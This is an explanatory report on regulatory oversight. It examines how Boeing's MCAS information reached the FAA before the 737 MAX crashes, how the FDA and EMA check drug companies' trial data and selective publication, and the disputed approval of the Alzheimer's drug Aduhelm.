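The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them in a different position. This changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became high. Without a correction, the design might not have met the FAA's handling rules. MCAS corrected the handling by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It did this automatically, and most pilots did not know it existed.

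The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS could then activate again. In its return-to-service review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

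Both crashes followed this pattern. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 with 189 people on board, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 with 157 on board, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

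### The 2016 redesign

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steadily tightening turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6 degrees. It still relied on one sensor. Christopher Hart, who chaired the expert team behind the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes the change in his covering letter as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

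Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the managers who approved the redesign, later told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers. Teal therefore lacked some of the same information as the FAA and could not have disclosed it.

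Others at Boeing questioned the safety of MCAS. In December 2015 a member of its ODA unit asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot, a unit member again raised the problem of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot who kept counteracting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The House committee found that the unit member's concerns never reached the FAA.

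### What Boeing withheld

Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA on changes to the MCAS flight-control software, including its much greater ability to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The article covers a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that Boeing failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes.

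Boeing also got the FAA's permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. It made the request on March 30, 2016, within hours of the managers' approval of the redesign. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request, though the timing looks suspicious.

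Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem routine. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to discount each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A member of the ODA unit agreed to the plan. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

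In the clearest case of withholding, a unit member failed to report the faulty cockpit alert in 2017. The angle-of-attack disagree alert tells pilots when the two sensors give different readings. The software tied it to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing complained to its supplier about this in August 2017 and decided to delay the fix until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked.

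Boeing publicly blamed the supplier, but it had tested and approved the software in July 2015. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. A working alert could have pointed pilots and mechanics to the faulty sensor, though it would not have stopped MCAS. This case is clearer than the disputes over what Boeing should have volunteered about MCAS, because Boeing knew that the aircraft it was delivering did not match the approved design.

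### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. It took the figure from FAA guidance for test flights, which commonly allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more before acting. The guidance includes this delay because test pilots know which fault is coming and could otherwise react unrealistically fast. According to JATR, manufacturers appeared to be using the same four seconds to predict how airline pilots would react to an unexpected fault.

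The assumption that pilots would react within four seconds made MCAS look harmless. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in that time, and Boeing did not expect a pilot to have trouble overcoming that. But the redesigned version would reach its limit of 2.5 degrees after about nine seconds. The further the stabiliser is out of position, and the faster the aircraft is flying, the harder it is to turn the manual wheel that moves it back.

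JATR's members could find no study that supported the FAA's figures. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected the event. In FAA studies of private pilots, some took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. The FAA required manufacturers to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was under one second, so Boeing could assume one second without evidence.

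Similar problems affected other parts of the certification. The FAA requires a manufacturer to show that an aircraft remains controllable when three seconds of movement have put the stabiliser out of position. Boeing based the test on the pilots' electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees per second, so it tested a displacement of 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, the displacement would have been 0.81 degrees.

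The safety assessment also relied on a favourable assumption about probability. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in 10 million. To meet this limit, the assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. The system's own failure probability could then be as high as one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷). JATR's members thought the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

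Boeing did not show the FAA its evidence against the four-second assumption. In a flight simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four members of its ODA unit knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents and said it was not required to. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had no such obligation, but called the omission inexcusable and argued for a legal duty to disclose such results.

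The simulator result is ambiguous. The House committee's main text presents ten seconds as the time the pilot took to react, but a footnote says that Boeing's hazard assessments found that a reaction time of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic. The footnote could describe a deliberately slow response, which would reveal little about how long pilots usually take. The test also took place more than three years before Boeing redesigned MCAS. Either way, Boeing knew that the safety of MCAS depended on a fast reaction and had good reason to test the more powerful version with ordinary airline crews.

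After the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, as part of the work to approve the aircraft's return to service. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, whose investigation began with information from whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. If the staff were right, the FAA was still not getting independent evidence on pilot reaction times, even though the earlier assumption about them had proved wrong.

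### Information that nobody assembled

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, and the agency's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials deciding on pilot training did not know how much had changed. The JATR team concluded that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that disconnected groups had each received too little information to see what the system could do.

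The certification documents added to the confusion because Boeing scattered the description of MCAS among them. It submitted many of them as revisions of the 737 NG's documents, since the MAX was legally a modified version of an existing aircraft. The table lists the main sources of information, who had them and what they contained.

| Source | Who had it | What it contained about MCAS |
|---|---|---|
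| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | The FAA and Boeing's ODA unit | No update for the low-speed version |
| Summary of the hazard assessment | The FAA, too late to influence the design | Conclusions without the full analysis or some important assumptions |
| Internal coordination sheets | Boeing | The detailed analysis, the assumptions and the simulator result |
| Flight crew operations manual | Airlines, pilots and the FAA board that assessed training | No explanation of MCAS |
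| Briefings | Some FAA staff | Unclear, since JATR could not see what Boeing had presented |

A single full description of MCAS might have changed the outcome. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to alter how heavy the control column felt to the pilot. JATR's members believed that FAA specialists who knew this would probably have demanded a formal paper on the issue. They thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column. They made this judgement with hindsight, but the team included specialists from nine foreign aviation authorities and had spent two weeks with Boeing's certification records.

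The FAA was partly responsible for this because it had delegated the MCAS safety documents to Boeing's unit. The House committee also found that communication among the FAA's offices was poor and that the agency did not ask Boeing enough questions. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. Even a company that disclosed everything could leave its regulator badly misinformed if it did so this way, in fragments and to different offices.

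### What the FAA knew after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash the FAA had much better information, but it still let the aircraft fly. On November 7, 2018, it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling unwanted stabiliser movement. The FAA named MCAS in a draft of the order but then deleted the reference. Boeing explained MCAS to its airline customers three days after the order, when some had asked about it.

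In December the FAA estimated that, without a correction to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. That month Boeing also told the FAA that it had not reassessed component failures after the redesign. It had never used a simulator to examine the combinations of failures that could set off MCAS, or their combined effects in the cockpit. The FAA did not consider any of this a breach of its rules.

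The FAA allowed flights to continue while Boeing corrected the software, and repeatedly said that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. The second crash came three months after the estimate of 15 crashes over 30 years. If those crashes were spread evenly, there would be one every two years, and the chance of at least one in any three months would be about 12%. That is extremely high for a single model, when the worldwide average was one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. A few more months of flying might still have seemed acceptable, because a crash in that time was unlikely, and would have seemed even less likely while most of the eventual fleet did not yet exist.

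The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. In December 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the crash estimate his agency had produced a year earlier.

Investigators have judged these months differently. The committee's staff accused Boeing and the FAA of gambling with public safety. According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that the FAA's steps were in line with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident. Both can be true, because the usual process may allow too much risk. More disclosure by Boeing would have done little to fix that problem, because the FAA already had an estimate alarming enough to act on.

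### Where the investigations differ

The main investigations broadly agree on how MCAS contributed to the crashes, but they explain the FAA's ignorance differently. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and regulatory capture at the FAA. They had about 600,000 pages of records, many from inside Boeing, so their evidence on what employees there knew is particularly strong. But it does not always show that employees meant to hide what they knew, and the staff's wording is sometimes stronger than their documents support.

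The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) put more weight on scattered information, outdated guidance and the FAA's limited involvement. It reached no conclusion on whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone. It was also more cautious in criticizing delegation, which it thought did not in itself compromise safety if the FAA was adequately involved.

The inspector general's reports fall between these positions. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification and made no recommendations. Press accounts of the timeline described what Boeing had failed to submit, but the House committee's senior Republicans, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, read it very differently. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, they said it showed that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the assumptions behind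 its decisions needed to be re-evaluated.

The 2021 audit found that process inadequate for new technology in an older design. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for modified aircraft to address this problem, and the other is for the FAA group that assesses pilot training to document its decisions better.

The final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, published in October 2019, gives the fullest account of why the Lion Air flight crashed. The investigators criticised the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about pilots, but they also identified a badly calibrated replacement sensor, an incomplete maintenance log and weaknesses in the crew's response. These other problems do not excuse the design, because an airliner has to tolerate a faulty sensor and an imperfect crew.

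### Boeing's reply and the criminal cases

Boeing maintained that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS during certification and found that it met the rules. In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing told the agency that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid because the system did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or safety. Its tone had changed by the time of the inspector general's 2021 audit, when it said it had cooperated extensively and "made meaningful improvements across our company", according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

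In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. The US Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Under this deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. The prosecutors said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, a much narrower account than the House committee's.

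Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. In November 2016 he told a colleague in a chat that MCAS was behaving wildly in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors argued that by then he knew MCAS worked at low speed and that he hid this from the FAA. His lawyers said the messages concerned a faulty simulator and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. A Texas jury acquitted him of all four remaining fraud charges in March 2022, after less than two hours of deliberation.

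The acquittal did not undo Boeing's admission, but it shows how hard it is to hold one employee criminally responsible when knowledge is divided within a company. The criminal cases concerned what Boeing told the officials responsible for training, and did not resolve whether Boeing should have given the FAA's engineers the simulator result.

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he doubted that the dismissal served the public interest. Some of the families asked a federal appeals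 court to reverse it, and the dispute continued into 2026.

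## How the FDA receives and checks drug companies' trial data

Boeing withheld its 2012 simulator result from the FAA and said no rule required disclosure. A drug company would find it much harder to withhold a result, because the FDA sees a trial's plan before the trial starts and individual patients' records after it ends. The agency can therefore redo the company's calculations, but only on data from a trial the company designed and ran.

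A sponsor could mislead the FDA by designing a trial that favours its drug, by choosing the most flattering analysis of a fair trial, or by submitting invented results. No single check catches all three. Reanalysing the data will expose a flattering analysis, but it will not fix a badly designed trial and may miss invented patients if the numbers look plausible. The FDA therefore also reviews designs in advance and sends inspectors to clinics.

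### One application from start to finish

Before a company tests an antidepressant against a placebo, for example, it sends the FDA a protocol stating who can take part, what dose they will receive and which outcome will decide whether the drug worked, such as the change in a depression score after eight weeks. For a new drug, the FDA has 30 days to object before human trials begin. It can stop a trial that would endanger patients, and it often advises on the design of later trials, but the company writes the protocol.

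The company also writes a statistical plan, which it should finish before anyone knows which patients received the drug. Fixing the outcomes and the analysis before the results are known is called pre-specification. For example, the company has to decide in the plan how to handle patients who drop out. One method treats a patient's last recorded score as the final one, while another uses the scores from all visits to estimate how the patient would have done. Both are respectable, but they can give different answers, so a company that chose between them afterwards could pick the one that made the drug look better.

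*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that failed on their planned analyses. A medical journal article combined the trials and handled dropouts by a method other than the planned one, which produced a statistically significant benefit. Combining the trials without changing the method would not have produced a significant result. The FDA classed both trials as negative because it judged them on the outcome and analysis fixed in advance.

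After the trials, the company submits its application with summary tables and patient-level data, meaning the trial records for each participant. An FDA statistician can repeat the planned analysis, check whether the company left out any participants, and see whether the result holds under other reasonable methods. If the company has switched to a different main outcome, the statistician can find the original one in the protocol.

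Inspectors then check the submitted data against patients' charts, laboratory reports and consent forms at the clinics. They usually visit only a few of the clinics in a large trial, and tend to choose those that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results. In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, inspectors found serious problems at the clinic of an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 of the roughly 24,000 patients and who later went to prison for fraud.

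If the FDA consults a committee of outside experts, the members question the company and the agency's staff in public and then vote, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. The members also depend on the information they are given. In January 2003 the FDA let its committee consider the Ketek trial without telling the members what inspectors had found, because a criminal investigation was under way. The committee recommended approval. The FDA later disregarded the trial and approved the drug in 2004 based on other evidence.

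### What the sponsor still chooses

The sponsor can make a drug look better by testing it against a weak comparator. Suppose 40% of patients recover on an old drug, 50% on the new one and 55% on the best drug available. A trial against the old drug would show a benefit of ten percentage points, and the FDA's reanalysis would confirm it, but patients would do better on the best available drug. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, acknowledge that the agency has been criticised for letting companies compare new drugs with ones that Americans no longer use.

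The sponsor's other choices can have similar effects. A rival drug is less effective if the dose is too low and causes more side effects if the dose is too high. A trial that excludes people with other illnesses may make a drug look safer than it will be in ordinary use. The sponsor may also propose a favourable surrogate endpoint. The FDA can object to any of these choices, but it needs to do so before the trial.

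The sponsor also decides how many trials to run. The maker of the antidepressant vilazodone ran seven placebo-controlled trials. Five failed and two succeeded, and the FDA approved the drug in 2011. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial. It would therefore have about a 0.06% chance of succeeding in two trials out of two, but about a 1.2% chance of succeeding in at least two out of seven, which is roughly 20 times as high.

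The FDA had reasons to discount some of the failures. Three of the five failed trials tested no more than 20 mg a day, while both successful ones used 40 mg, and trials of effective antidepressants often fail too. The FDA could weigh these reasons because it knew about all seven trials, whereas a doctor who relied on journals would have found only the two successes.

### Trials that the FDA saw and doctors did not

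Older antidepressants showed the same pattern as vilazodone. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 of these drugs with the published papers. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and three were reported accurately. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

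This made the drugs look 32% more effective overall, and from 11% to 69% more effective depending on the drug. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable results or journals had rejected them.

The 2022 follow-up applied the same method to four newer antidepressants. It counted a few of the older trials differently, so its figure for accurate reporting is 11% rather than three in 36. In the table, the effect size is the average difference between drug and placebo, divided by the spread of patients' scores.

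| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Unfavourable trials reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size from FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size from journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Reporting had improved, but while all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs were published accurately, only seven of the 15 others were. The remaining exaggeration is uncertain, because it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013.

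These comparisons are good evidence that the FDA sees more trial data than the public does, but weaker evidence that it sees all of it. They use the FDA's files as the complete record, so they cannot detect a trial that a company also hid from the agency.

### Registration and results reporting

Public registration gives outsiders some of the FDA's advantage, because they can see which trials took place and compare the published outcomes with the registered ones. The US government opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

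The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to register most drug trials after the earliest phase. They also had to post summary results, normally within a year of collecting the main data, whether or not a journal accepted them. Sponsors that miss the deadline can be fined for each day of delay.

Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford examined 4,209 trials whose results were due and reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them either on time or late. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Turner and colleagues reported that more than $5 billion in potential fines had accrued by 2022 and that the government had not collected them. They thought registration and reporting rules had probably played a major part in the improvement for antidepressants, but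 lawsuits and bad publicity may have brought about much of it anyway.

### Reanalysis in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has traditionally relied on companies' reports and summary tables. In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) noted that the EMA, unlike the FDA, did not reanalyse trials itself. To check the EMA's evidence, they identified 292 main studies behind drugs approved between 2017 and 2019, picked 62 at random and asked the sponsors for patient-level data.

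A research team obtained data for ten studies, after a median wait of 253 days. One researcher, who had not seen the published results, reanalysed each study from its protocol. The conclusions held for all 23 main outcomes, though in five of the studies the team first had to resolve differences from the original analysis.

The other 52 studies may have been just as sound, but nobody outside could check them. For 13 of them, the company said a further stage of the study was still running, and for nine it cited confidentiality. Pfizer refused one request, saying the project lacked scientific merit, although a journal had already reviewed and accepted the plan. Forty of the 52 studies belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy.

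Ten successes out of ten is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. Companies may also have been more willing to share data from trials they were confident in. The reanalyses could not test whether the trials had good comparators or whether the patients were real.

In one of the ten, the calculation was correct but the description was misleading. The protocol for a trial of esketamine for depression allowed a formal test of the lower dose only if the higher dose succeeded. The higher dose failed, but the published paper still reported a favourable result for the lower dose and described the trial as supportive evidence.

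The EMA began a pilot in 2022 to test whether analyzing patient-level data itself improved its assessments. Companies could volunteer the data with about ten applications. The FDA does this kind of analysis routinely. A voluntary pilot is a reasonable way for the EMA to learn what staff and software the work requires, but the agency will learn little from it about companies that would rather not send their data.

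Europe's regulator, the EMA, publishes more than the FDA in some respects. The FDA publishes its reviewers' medical and statistical assessments of drugs it approves, which made Turner's research possible. The EMA publishes assessments of both the drugs it approves and those it refuses. It also began publishing companies' own clinical reports for applications made from 2015, but it suspended most of this work around its move from London to Amsterdam and resumed it only in 2023. Neither agency routinely publishes patient-level data. Siebert and colleagues found that the EMA had planned to do so but had set no date.

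Independent researchers therefore depend on the company or on a regulator's discretion for trial data. *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* describes one team's attempt to get the data behind a drug for pregnancy sickness. Health Canada supplied the data only after the researchers signed a confidentiality agreement that stopped them from sharing it. The EMA had no data, and the FDA warned the researchers they might not receive a response.

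### Publishing the FDA's rejection letters

Until recently, the public often learned why the FDA had rejected a drug only from the company that made it. The agency explains a rejection in a complete response letter, which sets out its analysis of the data and the specific deficiencies it found, according to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters* database. In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of these letters. The release added limited new information because most of the letters were already public and all concerned drugs that the FDA had later approved, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*.

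That September, the FDA released 89 more letters, including some on drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. One company, Capricor, complained that it had received no warning and that the agency had misinterpreted its data. Such disagreements are useful to outsiders, who would otherwise hear only the company's account.

Publication has since been intermittent. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing rejection letters, arguing that the policy was unlawful and exposed confidential information. The agency paused publication that month and proposed a rule to strengthen the policy's legal basis, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. It released another 14 letters in July and said the pause was over, but by November it appeared to have stopped again, as Liu (2026) reported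 in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

The petitioning company raised a fair concern about redaction, since it listed letters in which the FDA had left sensitive details visible. The company asked for advance notice and ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*. That would address the concern without giving companies a veto, as long as the FDA made the final decision.

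### One trial instead of two

In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default require one successful trial with confirmatory evidence. The agency had usually expected two successful trials, although the law had allowed it to accept one with confirmatory evidence since 1997, and most cancer drugs were already approved that way. The confirmatory evidence can come from laboratory research on how the drug works, animal studies, related drugs or patients' ordinary medical records. As AJMC points out, the change mainly affects drugs for common diseases.

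Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial reduces the chance of approving a useless drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that this reduction matters less now that scientists understand better how drugs work, and that a single trial already takes a long time and costs $30 million to $150 million. They also say that reviewers could examine one trial more closely than two. They are right that repeating a trial does not fix a bad design, because two trials with the same weak comparator would both give misleading results.

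But besides guarding against chance, a second trial usually involves different clinics and patients, so fraud or an oddity in one trial is less likely to decide the outcome. The new default also makes it more important for the FDA to know about every trial. A company that ran five trials of a useless drug would have about a 12% chance of at least one success, and the FDA would need to see the failures to judge that success properly.

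Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). In June 2026 the FDA issued revised draft guidance on when one trial is enough, and it took comments on the draft until September 22. The revised draft puts more emphasis on the need for confirmatory evidence, according to *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (Mondaq, 2026).

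Closer scrutiny also depends on the FDA having enough reviewers, including statisticians to analyse patient-level data. The agency had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

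## Reanalysis after the fact: the approval of Aduhelm

The FDA had patient-level data from both main trials of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and its own statisticians to analyse them. It approved the drug in June 2021 over the statisticians' objections and without the support of its outside experts. Biogen, the sponsor, had run the two trials with the same design, but one succeeded and the other failed. The dispute was largely about Biogen's explanation for the failure, which relied on post hoc analysis (analysis chosen after seeing the results).

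Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the disease, but earlier drugs aimed at it had failed. Biogen began the two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in 2015. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports that EMERGE enrolled 1,638 patients with early Alzheimer's and ENGAGE enrolled 1,647, and that patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. Many of the paper's authors worked for Biogen.

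The main outcome was the change in a dementia score after 78 weeks. As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* explains, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them, then rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 for no impairment to 3 for severe impairment. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a rising score means the patient is getting worse.

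### Why Biogen stopped the trials

Futility stopping means ending a trial early because the results so far suggest that it is unlikely to succeed. It spares patients the side effects of a drug that probably does not work. To decide whether to stop, statisticians calculate the conditional power, the probability that the final result will favour the drug by a statistically significant margin. The calculation combines the existing data with an assumption about the patients who have not finished. Biogen had planned to stop both trials if this probability was below 20% for every dose in each trial.

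The calculation used data up to December 26, 2018, when about half the patients had been enrolled long enough to finish. It assumed that the drug's future effect would match the average across both trials. At that point, high-dose patients had declined 18% less than placebo patients in EMERGE but 15% more in ENGAGE. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the method predicted failure in both trials. An independent committee recommended stopping the trials, and Biogen announced on March 21, 2019 that it was ending them.

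With the results that had come in since December, the final dataset contained 65% more observations. In October 2019 Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded after all and that the company would apply for approval. Biogen had also recalculated the conditional power using each trial's own results. This gave 59% for the high dose in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, and with those figures the trials would have continued.

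Biogen chose the second method with hindsight. Even so, the failed forecast is a weak argument against the drug, because the final results replaced it. Stopping the trials early did more damage, because it left them incomplete. More than 40% of patients had no score at 78 weeks.

### What the two trials found

The table gives the results on the dementia score. The low-dose figures come from *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space*, in which Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023) compared the FDA's conflicting reviews of the data. They worked for Pentara, a statistical consultancy, and had written to the FDA and its advisory committee about the drug. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing, and a result below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

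| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.74 points | 1.56 points |
| Low dose compared with placebo | 0.26 points less (15%), p = 0.090 | 0.18 points less (12%), not significant |
| High dose compared with placebo | 0.39 points less (22%), p = 0.012 | 0.03 points more (2%), p = 0.833 |

Even in EMERGE, the successful trial, the average benefit was less than half a point, and half a point is the smallest change a clinician can record in any one of the six areas. A simple average of the two high-dose results is a benefit of 0.18 points, which is not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03).

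Biogen's positive result in EMERGE was on the trial's original primary outcome. The FDA had agreed to the trials' design and planned analysis in 2015, and Biogen followed that plan except that it left out data collected after the trials stopped. High-dose patients in EMERGE also did better on three secondary measures of thinking and daily life. Taken alone, EMERGE was respectable evidence, but Biogen needed post hoc analysis to explain why ENGAGE should not count against it.

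### Biogen's explanation for the failure

Biogen's main explanation was that fewer ENGAGE patients had received enough of the drug. About two-thirds of the patients in both trials carried a gene variant, ApoE ε4, that made brain swelling more likely on aducanumab. In the high-dose groups, carriers at first received up to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while other patients received up to 10. In March 2017 Biogen raised the carriers' target to 10. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE by then, so fewer of its patients benefited from the change. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE reached full dosing.

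Mallinckrodt, Tian and colleagues set out Biogen's case in detail in *Investigating Partially Discordant Results in Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab* (2023). When they excluded the first 800 patients to enrol in each trial, the high dose appeared to slow decline by 29% in ENGAGE and 24% in EMERGE. They also found nine high-dose patients in ENGAGE whose scores worsened by more than eight points, a higher number than in the other groups. One such patient could cancel out the average benefit of 20 others.

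Eight of those nine patients were among the first 800, so excluding the early patients removed most of the rapid decliners as well as most of the underdosed patients. Mallinckrodt and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the two effects, and called their findings a partial explanation that did not replace the planned result.

The dosing explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results of ENGAGE's low-dose group. High-dose patients in ENGAGE received more of the drug than low-dose patients, even before the change, but did slightly worse. If underdosing were the whole problem, the high-dose group should have done at least as well. Rapid decliners might account for some of the gap, but when Dickson and colleagues reported results without them, the benefit was still only 0.09 points in ENGAGE, compared with 0.42 in EMERGE.

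### The statistical reviewer's objections

Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, recommended against approval. He thought the placebo group in EMERGE might by chance have declined faster after the dose increase, which would make the drug look better than it was. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* quotes his view that there was "compellingly conflicting phase 3 evidence". He wanted Biogen to run another trial.

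Massie also worried that patients and doctors could guess who was receiving the drug. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in 42% of high-dose patients in EMERGE, compared with 10% on placebo, and patients who know about the swelling may answer interview questions more hopefully. Biogen had tried to prevent this bias by using separate raters who did not know about the scans. Dickson and colleagues noted that the high dose's benefit grew to 0.57 points when the analysis excluded everything recorded after such a finding, whereas it should have shrunk if guessing had inflated it. But that analysis had final scores for only 172 high-dose patients, down from 299.

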